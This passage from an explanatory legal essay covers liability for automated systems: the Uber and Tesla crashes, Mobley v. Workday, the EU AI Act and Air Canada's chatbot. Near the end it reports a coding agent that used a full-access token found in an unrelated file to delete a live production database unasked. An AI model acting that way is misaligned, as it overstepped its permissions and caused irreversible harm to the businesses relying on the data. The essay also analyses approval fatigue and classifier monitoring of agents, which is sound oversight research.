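The local county attorney's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the charging decision to a neighbouring county. In a one-page letter, that county's attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether the evidence was too weak or the criminal law did not cover what Uber had done. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family.

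Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). She also had to pay restitution to the victims, including insurance companies (Armstrong & Getty's *Backup Driver Of Self-Driving Uber Pleads Guilty In Pedestrian Death Case* (2023)).

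The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. In fact, Uber had also given her the recording work, although she had not needed to use the tablet in the last 19 minutes. Her lawyer replied that Uber had made a crash only a matter of time by putting her in the car without a second employee.

The two sides also disagreed about what she was looking at. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her, and records showed it streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers said that the show was playing on the passenger seat while she read a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone. She had earlier told investigators that she was using the tablet, but the tablet's data contradicted this. Because she pleaded guilty, no trial tested the lawyers' account, which, if true, would make Uber's own communications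 part of the distraction.

### The crash in Key Largo

*Benavides v. Tesla* concerns a car sold to an ordinary customer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer and control speed, but the driver must stay attentive. McGee pressed the accelerator to go faster than Autopilot's 45 mph limit for that road, then dropped his phone and reached for it. At 62 mph (100 km/h), the car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

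The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) set out the evidence before the trial. The car had detected the stop sign, the Chevrolet and a pedestrian, but it gave no audible warning and never applied its emergency brakes. The parties disputed whether McGee had disabled the emergency braking by pressing the accelerator. About a minute before the crash, a visual alert had warned him that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it.

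McGee admitted that it was his job to watch for stop signs and said he had believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle. In the three months he had owned it, he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often got Autopilot back by pulling over and shifting into park, then into drive. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use. According to Tesla's manual, the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet he was able to use it on a two-lane country road.

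In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette Law School (2025). Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* (2026) reports that the jury set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

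### Why the jury could hold both responsible

The jury had to judge both McGee's conduct and Tesla's. McGee's fault depended on whether he had driven with reasonable care, and he plainly had not. Tesla's depended on whether it had sold a defective product, and a product can still be defective when a driver uses it carelessly, if the maker could have foreseen that carelessness. Tesla had already recorded 23 strikeouts, so it could hardly claim that McGee's inattention was unforeseeable.

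Tesla argued that the driver was to blame, not Autopilot. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that the judge largely rejected this as a reason to end the case before trial. A jury had cleared Tesla in an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the driver suing the company had been drinking. Benavides Leon and Angulo, however, were bystanders who had never agreed to rely on Autopilot, which probably made it harder to argue that the driver's fault should defeat their claims.

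The crash would probably not have happened if McGee had looked up, but it might also have been prevented if the car had braked for the Chevrolet. Tesla's best evidence came from the plaintiffs' own experts, who accepted that McGee might have been distracted and crashed even without Autopilot. Other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. Tesla's 33% share of the fault is therefore open to argument, although a civil jury does not need certainty to assign it.

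The split also affected what the victims could collect. Tesla, the only defendant at the trial, did not have to pay the other 67% of the compensatory damages, about $86 million, so any of that money had to come from McGee or his insurer. Where each party pays only its own share, assigning more blame to an individual can leave more of the award uncollectable. This is a liability gap even though the victims have won. The punitive damages would more than cover the gap here, but European courts rarely award them.

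### The appeal

The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, lists the case as pending. It filed a brief supporting Tesla in July and argues that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry.

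Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis, partly because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This is not very persuasive, since a company with a minority share of the fault can still deserve punishment for its conduct. The amount is easier to challenge. The attorneys general of the same three states want the court to limit punitive damages, if it allows any, to three times the "net" compensatory damages. If "net" means Tesla's own $43 million share, the maximum would be just under $130 million, and Tesla would owe about $170 million in total. If it means the full $129 million in compensatory damages, the $200 million punitive award is already well below the limit.

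The case also shows how much a victim can depend on the manufacturer for evidence. Electrek reported that the trial judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations, after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

### The moral crumple zone and the liability sponge

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure over which she had only limited control, protecting the technology and its makers. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

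The legal scholar Melanie Fink similarly warns that the human overseer required by Article 14 of the AI Act may become a "liability sponge", a person who is held responsible when the system fails. A company could point to the recruiter who confirmed a rejection and say that a competent human had made the decision.

The criminal case over Herzberg's death fits these warnings in one respect, because only Vasquez was convicted even though Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted automatic braking, removed the second operator and left the recordings unwatched. But Elish's idea concerns people with limited control, and Vasquez could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road. The Tesla verdict is evidence that blame does not always fall only on the nearest human, although the jury put two-thirds of it on the driver.

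### When the supervisor should answer for it

The natural reply to Elish and Fink is that a supervisor who neglects a feasible task should be held responsible. Otherwise a company could pay someone to watch a dangerous machine and that person could ignore it without consequence. Both Vasquez and McGee could have done their task in the seconds before their crashes. In Tempe, the street lights were on and nothing blocked the view. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. Vasquez had completed her training, and investigators found no evidence of fatigue.

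McGee's task was even easier. He accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) away. At 62 mph, a speed he had chosen himself, it would take about 11 seconds to cover that distance.

In Tempe, though, the job also required Vasquez to sit alone and stay alert for hours while software drove correctly almost all the time. People do this badly, as the vigilance research predicts. Uber required a break only after four and a half hours of sustained driving. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. It also put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds and reported the lapse to a supervisor. Uber could have taken these steps before the crash, and they would have made the task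 much more feasible.

It is therefore fair to hold Vasquez responsible for using a phone, and Uber for creating a job in which some operator was likely to stop paying attention. Her responsibility does not reduce the company's. If she had been watching the road but had relied on the car to warn her, the case for blaming her would have been far weaker, because the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to act.

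Tesla did more than Uber to monitor the person at the wheel, since the car detected McGee's inattention and warned him repeatedly. Tesla's failure was that, despite the warnings, he could still restore Autopilot in moments. Advertising had also encouraged drivers to trust the system. Tesla said in one commercial that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". There is no evidence that McGee saw it, but he had probably watched online videos about the car's features, one of which showed drivers with their hands off the wheel.

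The same distinction applies to office work. A recruiter who has time to read 30 files but confirms them unread has neglected a feasible task, but the task is not feasible for a recruiter who has only 48 seconds per file.

### What an employee overseer would face in the EU

When the European Commission writes new vehicle rules, it must take Article 14 into account, but it need not consider the deployer's duties in Article 26. A private motorist like McGee would not be a deployer under the AI Act in any case. Vehicle law has some safeguards of its own. For example, EU law set July 2026 as the date from which every newly registered car must have a system that warns distracted drivers.

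An employee, such as a recruiter or loan officer, who oversees a high-risk system is in a different position. The Act's fines fall on the provider or deployer, so any personal consequences for the employee come mainly from national law, which varies.

If the overseer's carelessness harms someone, the victim will usually sue the employer, which has more money and in most member states is liable for what employees do in the course of their work. In France, the Court of Cassation held in *Costedoat* (2000) that employees who stay within their assigned task are not personally liable to outsiders, although later rulings made exceptions, notably for intentional crimes. In Germany, an employee who negligently injures someone can owe damages personally under section 823 of the Civil Code. That section generally excludes purely financial loss, so a recruiter who negligently confirms a faulty score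 would rarely owe the applicant anything. An applicant claiming discrimination would normally sue the employer.

The employer may then try to recover its loss from the employee. German labour courts divide the cost according to the degree of fault. The employee pays nothing for slight negligence, a share for ordinary negligence, and usually everything for gross negligence, though courts can reduce the sum if it is far out of proportion to the employee's pay. A test driver who streamed television at the wheel could therefore owe a great deal, while a recruiter who missed one error in 300 files would probably owe nothing. The same scale determines how much of a victim's claim the employee can pass on to the employer, but that right is worth little if the employer is insolvent. Dutch law generally makes employees pay only for intent or deliberate recklessness.

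The overseer could also receive a warning or lose her job. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects workers against unjustified dismissal, but national law supplies most of the detail. Once Article 26 applies, an employer that gave its recruiter 300 files for one afternoon should find it harder to treat the errors she missed as misconduct, because the Act requires the employer to give her adequate support.

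Fink's warning is therefore more convincing for discipline and criminal law than for compensation. An employer can pay damages on an employee's behalf, but it cannot take over a criminal conviction. German criminal law punishes only individuals, although authorities can impose administrative fines on companies for offences by their managers, including failures of supervision. A fatal accident in Germany could end much as the one in Tempe did, with a conviction for the overseer and at most a fine for the company.

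## Hiring software: Workday, its customers and rejected applicants

An employer that owes compensation to a rejected applicant may have bought its screening software from another company. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the leading American case on such software, the applicants sued the vendor and none of the employers. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

### Mobley's claim and Workday's defence

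Workday sells software that employers use to collect, sort and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. According to *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), an order by Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, he alleged he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and got none of them. One employer turned him down less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. Hewlett Packard rejected him for a position that allegedly required the same qualifications as the contract role he held there. Some employers made him take a Workday-branded assessment or personality test, which he said was likely to screen out people with depression or anxiety.

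The surviving claims rest on disparate impact, the theory that a hiring practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended that.

Workday's main defence is that employers make the decisions. Its customers can switch the AI features on or off, or ignore them. One feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job posting and rates the match from "strong" to "low". Workday argued that it doesn't recommend applicants or screen them out. In her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Lin found this hard to reconcile with Workday's own website, which advertised AI-driven "job recommendations".

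The company also denies wrongdoing, saying in a statement that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits" (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). This would be a good answer to a claim of intentional discrimination but a weaker one to a claim of disparate impact, because a seemingly neutral qualification, such as an unbroken work history, can disadvantage people who have been ill or have cared for a relative.

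### How a vendor can be an employer's agent

Judge Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because it did not support his argument that laws written for employers and employment agencies covered Workday. Mobley filed a more detailed complaint, and in July 2024 she allowed part of it to proceed.

Federal discrimination law defines "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer, and an employer cannot avoid liability by delegating hiring to someone else. Mobley alleged that Workday's customers had delegated the rejection of applicants to its software. If so, Workday was doing part of an employer's traditional job and could be liable as the employers' agent.

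The judge distinguished Workday's software, which allegedly helped to decide who should advance, from a spreadsheet. If an employer sorts applicants by age in a spreadsheet and refuses to interview the older ones, the company that made the spreadsheet is not liable, because the spreadsheet only applied the employer's criteria.

*Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers* describes a hypothetical that Judge Lin used to explain why the law needs this rule. An employer's software screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the developer intended this but the employer did not. Without agent liability, the applicants might have nobody to sue for intentional discrimination. Treating software differently from human decision-makers would "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws", she wrote, in a passage quoted in O'Hagan Meyer's *Can AI Discriminate?*

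She rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. At this stage she had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, so the ruling established that a vendor can be liable but did not decide whether Workday is. The rejection came in the middle of the night, which suggests that a machine sent it. But the machine might have been applying a rule set by the employer, such as a required certificate, in which case Workday would be in the position of the spreadsheet maker.

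### What the court has allowed since

In May 2025 Judge Lin let the age claim go ahead as a collective action, which people aged 40 and over can choose to join. They are eligible only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application without recommending them, and either passed that result to the employer or rejected them automatically.

The judge applied a standard close to plausibility and relied mainly on the complaint and the declarations of four other applicants. The only immediate effect of her ruling was that potential members would receive notice of the case. She did not decide whether the software disadvantaged older people.

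Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the relevant period, and that the notice could therefore reach hundreds of millions of people. News reports have repeated the figure to describe the size of the case, but it counts applications, not people, and includes rejections that did not involve Workday's AI.

Identifying the members was difficult because applicants generally don't know which employers had turned on the AI features. The court did not want to expose Workday's customer list, so its *Notice of Tentative Ruling* of August 2025 proposed that applicants themselves type in the employers' names. In the EU, Article 26 of the AI Act should make identifying affected applicants easier once it applies, because it will require employers to tell applicants about their use of a high-risk system.

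In March 2026 the court confirmed that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims over age, as Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. Workday wanted to appeal immediately, but in July the judge refused to allow it, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

Workday had also argued that under California law it could be liable only if its customers were. In an order of 22 June 2026, the court held that an agent is directly liable for its own conduct, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. A vendor can therefore be liable under California law even if its customer is not.

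The court also let one plaintiff pursue a claim that hiring software can infer illness from signs such as medical leave. Her claim resembles the earlier example of the applicant with a career break. Workday objected that she did not have permission to add this theory, and the court decided only that she did. It did not find that Workday's software works this way.

Private lawsuits like this one have become more important in the United States. In April 2025 President Trump directed two federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. One of them, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, had earlier supported Mobley in court.

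### Who has the data

To prove disparate impact, the applicants need to know who applied, how the software rated them and whom the employers rejected. Workday stores this information for its customers. But under its standard contract, the customer "owns all right, title and interest" to its own content, according to CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026).

In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. The contract lets Workday disclose data under a court order, but Beeler held that this did not give it control of the data. A year earlier, Judge Lin had cited a court-order exception in Workday's contracts as a reason to expect the company could identify people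 to notify.

The applicants had also subpoenaed third parties for the data, and some of these third parties told them to get it from Workday. The court encouraged everyone to cooperate. This comes close to a liability gap, but the dispute was over evidence, and no one had yet reached the question of fault.

Workday also kept its bias tests confidential. Its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected the results. Workday could mention in a public fact sheet that the tests existed without losing that protection. There is a decent argument for privilege, since companies might test less if they had to give their opponents every bad result. But applicants, and employers choosing a product, can't rely much on a vendor's statement that it tests for bias if nobody outside the company can see the results.

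The applicants won access to the workforce reports that Workday files with federal agencies. Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff, so these reports may show what it knew about disparities.

### The position in December 2026

On 10 November Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse nationwide class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday argues that for most of those who joined "there is no evidence" that its AI scored them. It also says the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

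These are Workday's arguments, and the court has not ruled on them. The applicants lost their bid to get Workday's customers' data, so the thin evidence does not show that the software was harmless. But they still have the burden of proof, and they could lose a valid claim for lack of data.

Workday's best argument comes from the applicants' own declarations, which named 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not, and reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both groups. The AI cannot have caused the rejections at the second group. This weakens any inference of bias from a long run of rejections, including Mobley's, but doesn't rule bias out. Almost everyone who applies for hundreds of jobs is rejected for most of them. A biased tool might lower an older applicant's chance of an interview from 6% to 4%, and most of their applications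 would fail either way. Only data on many applicants would reveal a difference of that size.

Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Her decision will determine whether the applicants can sue together, and few could afford to sue alone.

### Article 25: how a customer becomes the provider

Under the AI Act, a vendor like Workday would normally be the provider of its hiring software and each employer a deployer. Article 25 changes this in three situations. A customer takes on the provider's obligations if it:

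1. puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
2. substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk;
3. changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The parties can contract out of the first rule by allocating the obligations differently. It is also somewhat unclear how the rule applies to ordinary career pages. Mobley reached Workday's platform through employers' own websites, where an applicant may see only the employer's logo. It seems too broad to treat every employer with a logo on its career page as having put its name on the ranking software behind it. The rule more plausibly covers an employer that gives the tool its own product name.

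The second rule depends on what counts as a substantial modification. A change counts only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, the check the provider carries out before sale to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect the system's compliance or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. A vendor can therefore assess more settings in advance to widen the range of changes its customers can make without substantially modifying the system. If a model keeps learning from an employer's choices, the vendor can plan the range of changes beforehand, and changes within that range do not count as substantial modifications.

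When a customer becomes the provider, the original vendor stops being the provider of that specific system. The vendor must still cooperate, supply the necessary information and give reasonable technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

Article 25 also requires a company that supplies a component, tool or service for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Workday's products show why this is necessary. Two different companies built the three disputed features, according to its November filings, and Workday has said that another feature only connects employers to third-party AI. The duty does not apply to most free and open-source components, but it does cover open-source general-purpose AI models.

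Employers would benefit from examples of where configuring a system ends and modifying it begins. The Act requires the Commission to write guidance that covers both human oversight and Article 25, and to explain substantial modification. It also gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines, with practical examples, on which systems are high-risk, but the Commission missed that date. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts.

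### Three ways to use a hiring tool

The duties depend on what the employer does with the software. An automatic rejection threshold can lead to two different results, so it takes up two rows:

| What the employer does | Who owes design for oversight | Who owes staffing | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the default settings | Vendor | Employer | Vendor has the model and tests; employer has the hiring decisions; either may control the logs |
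| Sets a rejection threshold that the vendor offers | Vendor | Employer | The same, but the employer also knows the threshold and why it chose it |
| Adds automatic rejection against the vendor's instructions | Probably the employer | Employer | Split, and the vendor must help |
| Builds its own tool on a general-purpose model | Employer | Employer | Mostly the employer; the supplier knows how it made and changed the model |

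With default settings, the main uncertainty is who must keep the logs. The provider and the deployer must each keep the automatic logs that are under its control. Workday's dispute over applicant data was also about the meaning of "control". If the vendor stores the logs and the contract says that the employer owns them, each could claim that the other controls them. A European court might well reject both claims, but the logs may no longer exist by then.

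An employer that uses a threshold offered by the vendor remains a deployer, because the vendor should have assessed that option. The vendor must then also design oversight for automatic rejection, for example by having the software send a sample of rejected files to a recruiter and making rejections easy to reverse. The employer must assign someone competent to review the rejections. It must also comply with Article 22 of the GDPR, because no human takes part in the rejection.

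The choice of cut-off score can turn a small disparity into a large one. Suppose 90% of men and 85% of women score above 50, while 30% of men and 18% of women score above 80. Women pass at 94% of the men's rate with a cut-off of 50, but at only 60% of it with a cut-off of 80. As a rule of thumb, US regulators treat a ratio below 80% as a warning sign. If the vendor tests the tool only at 50 and an employer then moves the cut-off to 80, the vendor can truthfully report a small difference and the employer can truthfully say it did not change the model. The vendor should test the tool across the range of cut-offs it offers, and the employer should check the results at the one it uses.

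If the vendor's instructions require a recruiter to read every file, and the employer writes a script that rejects low scorers automatically, the employer breaches its duty as a deployer to follow the instructions. The script is probably also a substantial modification, because the vendor did not plan for it and the oversight the vendor designed no longer works. The employer would then be responsible for the system's design as well as for staffing its oversight. The vendor could hardly refuse to help on the grounds that it had told customers not to make the system high-risk, since the system was already high-risk when sold.

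An employer that builds its own screening tool on a general-purpose model, such as one behind a popular chatbot, is both provider and deployer from the start, so it needs a conformity assessment as well as a trained recruiter. The model's supplier must give the employer documentation on what the model can and cannot do, but may know little about how it ranks CVs.

A less deliberate version, in which a recruiter pastes 50 CVs into an ordinary chatbot and asks for the best ten, is probably common. The employer might say that it only used the chatbot and did not change its purpose. A regulator has good reason to resist that reading, because it would let a company avoid the high-risk rules by not building anything. But if the employer counts as the provider, it takes on all of a provider's duties and may be unable to meet them, because it would have almost none of the evidence they require. If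 the chatbot's supplier prohibits high-risk uses in its terms, Article 25 does not oblige it to help the employer.

### What vendor contracts can and cannot shift

A contract cannot change who owes a duty under the AI Act, except where a customer puts its name on the system, but it can determine which company ultimately bears the cost. Business software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability, often at the fees for a certain period, and exclude indirect losses. Companies usually keep negotiated terms confidential, so it is hard to establish how often hiring software contracts include these limits and how high the caps are.

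In a hypothetical case, an employer pays €60,000 a year for a hiring tool under a contract that caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. A fault in the model leads to discrimination claims that cost the employer €400,000. The employer can recover at most €60,000 from the vendor, so it bears at least €340,000 itself, although it could not have repaired the model.

The cap does not bind the applicants, who never agreed to it. It still affects them if they can sue only the employer and the employer cannot pay. It also reduces the vendor's incentive to find the fault.

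Workday's data clause has affected the case more than any cap so far. The clause gives customers ownership of applicants' data, which is sensible and protects privacy, but it also meant that the court did not require Workday, which stores the data, to produce it. CDF Labor Law warns employers that applicants may subpoena them for the data instead.

### Equality law and the burden of proof

EU law bans discrimination in hiring on grounds of sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. The ban already applies, regardless of when the AI Act's rules take effect. It also covers indirect discrimination, the counterpart to disparate impact in US law, in which a seemingly neutral criterion puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The employer can defend the criterion by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary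 way to achieve it.

The law also shifts the burden of proof. Once an applicant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer must prove that it did not discriminate. If the evidence is inconclusive, the employer loses, whereas the plaintiffs in Mobley's case may lose on inconclusive evidence.

Secrecy can help establish the presumption. In *Danfoss* (1989), the CJEU considered a pay system that employees could not understand. It held that once women showed they earned less on average across a relatively large group, the employer had to prove the system was fair. In *Meister* (2012), a rejected applicant wanted to know whether the company had hired someone else. The CJEU held that she had no right to this information, but that a court could take into account the employer's refusal to disclose anything.

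The applicant who scored 54 after two years caring for a parent could argue indirect sex discrimination. She might show that women take such breaks more often than men, and that the employer used a score and refused to explain her result. A national court might find this sufficient, though it could also want evidence that the model penalises breaks. If the burden of proof shifts, the employer has to show that the score did not disadvantage women or that penalising breaks was justified. It would struggle to do either without the vendor's tests, so an employer that buys software without access to them is taking a legal risk.

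Suing the vendor may be harder in Europe than in California. In 2014 Germany's Federal Labour Court held that a rejected applicant could claim compensation for discrimination under the Equal Treatment Act only from the employer, not from the recruitment agency. If a recruitment agency isn't liable for compensation under that law, a software vendor probably isn't either. Other member states may treat vendors differently, since the EU directives leave much of the detail to national law.

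German law also caps this compensation at three months' pay for applicants who would not have got the job even without discrimination. On a monthly salary of €3,500, that is €10,500. An applicant generally has to claim within two months of being rejected. If she asks for her data first, the employer has one month to answer under the GDPR and can extend this by two more in complex cases. She may therefore have to accuse the employer of discrimination before she sees her score.

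## AI agents acting for companies

Hiring software mostly scores applications and leaves the next step to the employer. Companies also use AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps with software tools without a person approving each one. An agent may answer a customer, issue a refund or change a database. When it makes a mistake, the company that runs it may try to blame the software, as an airline did early on with a simple chatbot.

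### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight to Toronto. According to the chatbot there, travellers could claim the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, even if they had already flown. The page it linked to ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid the full fare for two flights and applied in time, but Air Canada refused the refund. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

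Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the airline considered the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the website, and that customers did not have to check one page against another.

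The ruling is narrow. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a lack of reasonable care. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the chatbot, so the tribunal could easily find that the company had been careless. A company that could prove it had tested its chatbot thoroughly might win a similar case, leaving the customer to bear the loss. The ruling also did not come from a court, as Business Law Today points out.

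Still, regulators are rejecting the same excuse. According to Nannini and colleagues, Spain's data protection authority confirmed in February 2026 that a company remains responsible for the personal data its agent processes, however autonomous the agent is. In the United States, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has refused to treat agents as independent actors (Brinsa, 2026, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*). But Air Canada was the only company Moffatt could have blamed, whereas an agent that acts in other companies' systems usually involves several companies.

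### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database those firms depended on in nine seconds. The software company Cursor made the agent, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The cloud company Railway hosted the data.

Crane, the founder of PocketOS, gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live data. To delete the volume, it used an access token, a kind of password for software, that it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to the whole Railway account.

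| Company | What it had allowed or controlled |
|---|---|
| PocketOS | Created the token and kept it where the agent could read it; relied on written rules for the agent; had no recent backup outside Railway's volume |
| Cursor | Supplied the agent and its standing instructions; advertised guardrails against destructive actions |
| Anthropic | Supplied the model |
| Railway | Issued a token with full access; deleted volumes immediately when a program asked, although people using its website had 48 hours to undo a deletion |

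Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, but nothing prevented it from doing so. Crane blamed Railway for offering only all-powerful tokens. Railway replied that narrower tokens existed, but that its process for creating a token had not made the choice obvious (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). If that is right, PocketOS could have avoided the deletion by using a different token, but Railway had made it easy to pick the wrong one. A risk owner at PocketOS would have had to find out what each token could do before letting an agent work anywhere it could access that token.

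When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken, which he called a confession. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything after the event. The rule it quoted is more informative. It prohibited destructive commands in git, the tool programmers use to track versions of their code, unless the user asked for them. A sensible employee would have understood that deleting a database was also prohibited, but the rule did not include this. A company has to withhold the ability to delete rather than rely on such rules. Nannini and colleagues had warned earlier that month that telling a model not to delete files is not a security control, since the model may not comply.

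When customers arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of bookings made in the previous three months. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway restored the data from backups kept elsewhere on Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane.

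The data survived, but the rental firms and PocketOS had already borne the weekend's losses. Crane said he had contacted lawyers. The rental firms had bought their software from PocketOS, so they would presumably have to claim against it first, and PocketOS would then have to try to recover the money from Cursor or Railway under its contracts with them.

Other customers could not count on recovering their data. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for help after losing a volume through the same type of command on 13 April. A Railway employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent, as the documentation said. After the PocketOS case, Railway made deletions by programs reversible for 48 hours, as deletions by people already were (Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026)). This small design change protects customers whether or not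 anyone is watching their agents.

PocketOS had at least chosen to use an agent. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that agents have also entered outside companies' systems during tests, and that OpenAI faces a lawsuit over its agents' attacks.

### Approval by habit

No one could have read the command and pressed a stop button within nine seconds. An agent can instead be made to ask for approval first, as Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was originally set to do before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people approve so many requests that they stop paying attention to them.

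Users reject only 3% of these approval requests but 39% of the agent's plans for whole tasks, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. About 62% of users have switched approval off or told the agent to stop asking about commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with approval off. By June 2026, half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. An earlier Anthropic study, covered in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, found that new users automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, and that people gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience.

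A 97% approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, because most commands are harmless and an attentive user would approve nearly all of them too. A controlled study by Anthropic provides better evidence. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions in which one request, made to look routine, was for a dangerous command. They caught it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time if they had already answered 50 or more requests.

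Anthropic published these figures when it made "auto mode" the default on four of its paid plans. In auto mode, a separate AI classifier checks commands in place of the user, and it caught 89% of the dangerous ones in the same study. Anthropic therefore had an interest in showing that users' checks worked badly. The data also comes from one product used mostly by programmers, and an accounts clerk approving payments might be more careful. But the fall from 13.6% to 5% fits the research on vigilance, which gives no reason to expect clerks to avoid a similar decline.

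For a high-risk system, a classifier like this could count as one of the provider's risk controls under Article 9. It could not count as human oversight, because Article 14 requires oversight by natural persons. A provider that relied on command-by-command approval to satisfy Article 14 would therefore be using the check that did much worse in the study. It would do better to keep the classifier and ask people to review plans, which they do seem to read. (Some of the 39% were probably rejected for reasons of taste rather than safety, but even that takes some reading.)

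### Twenty steps at 99 per cent

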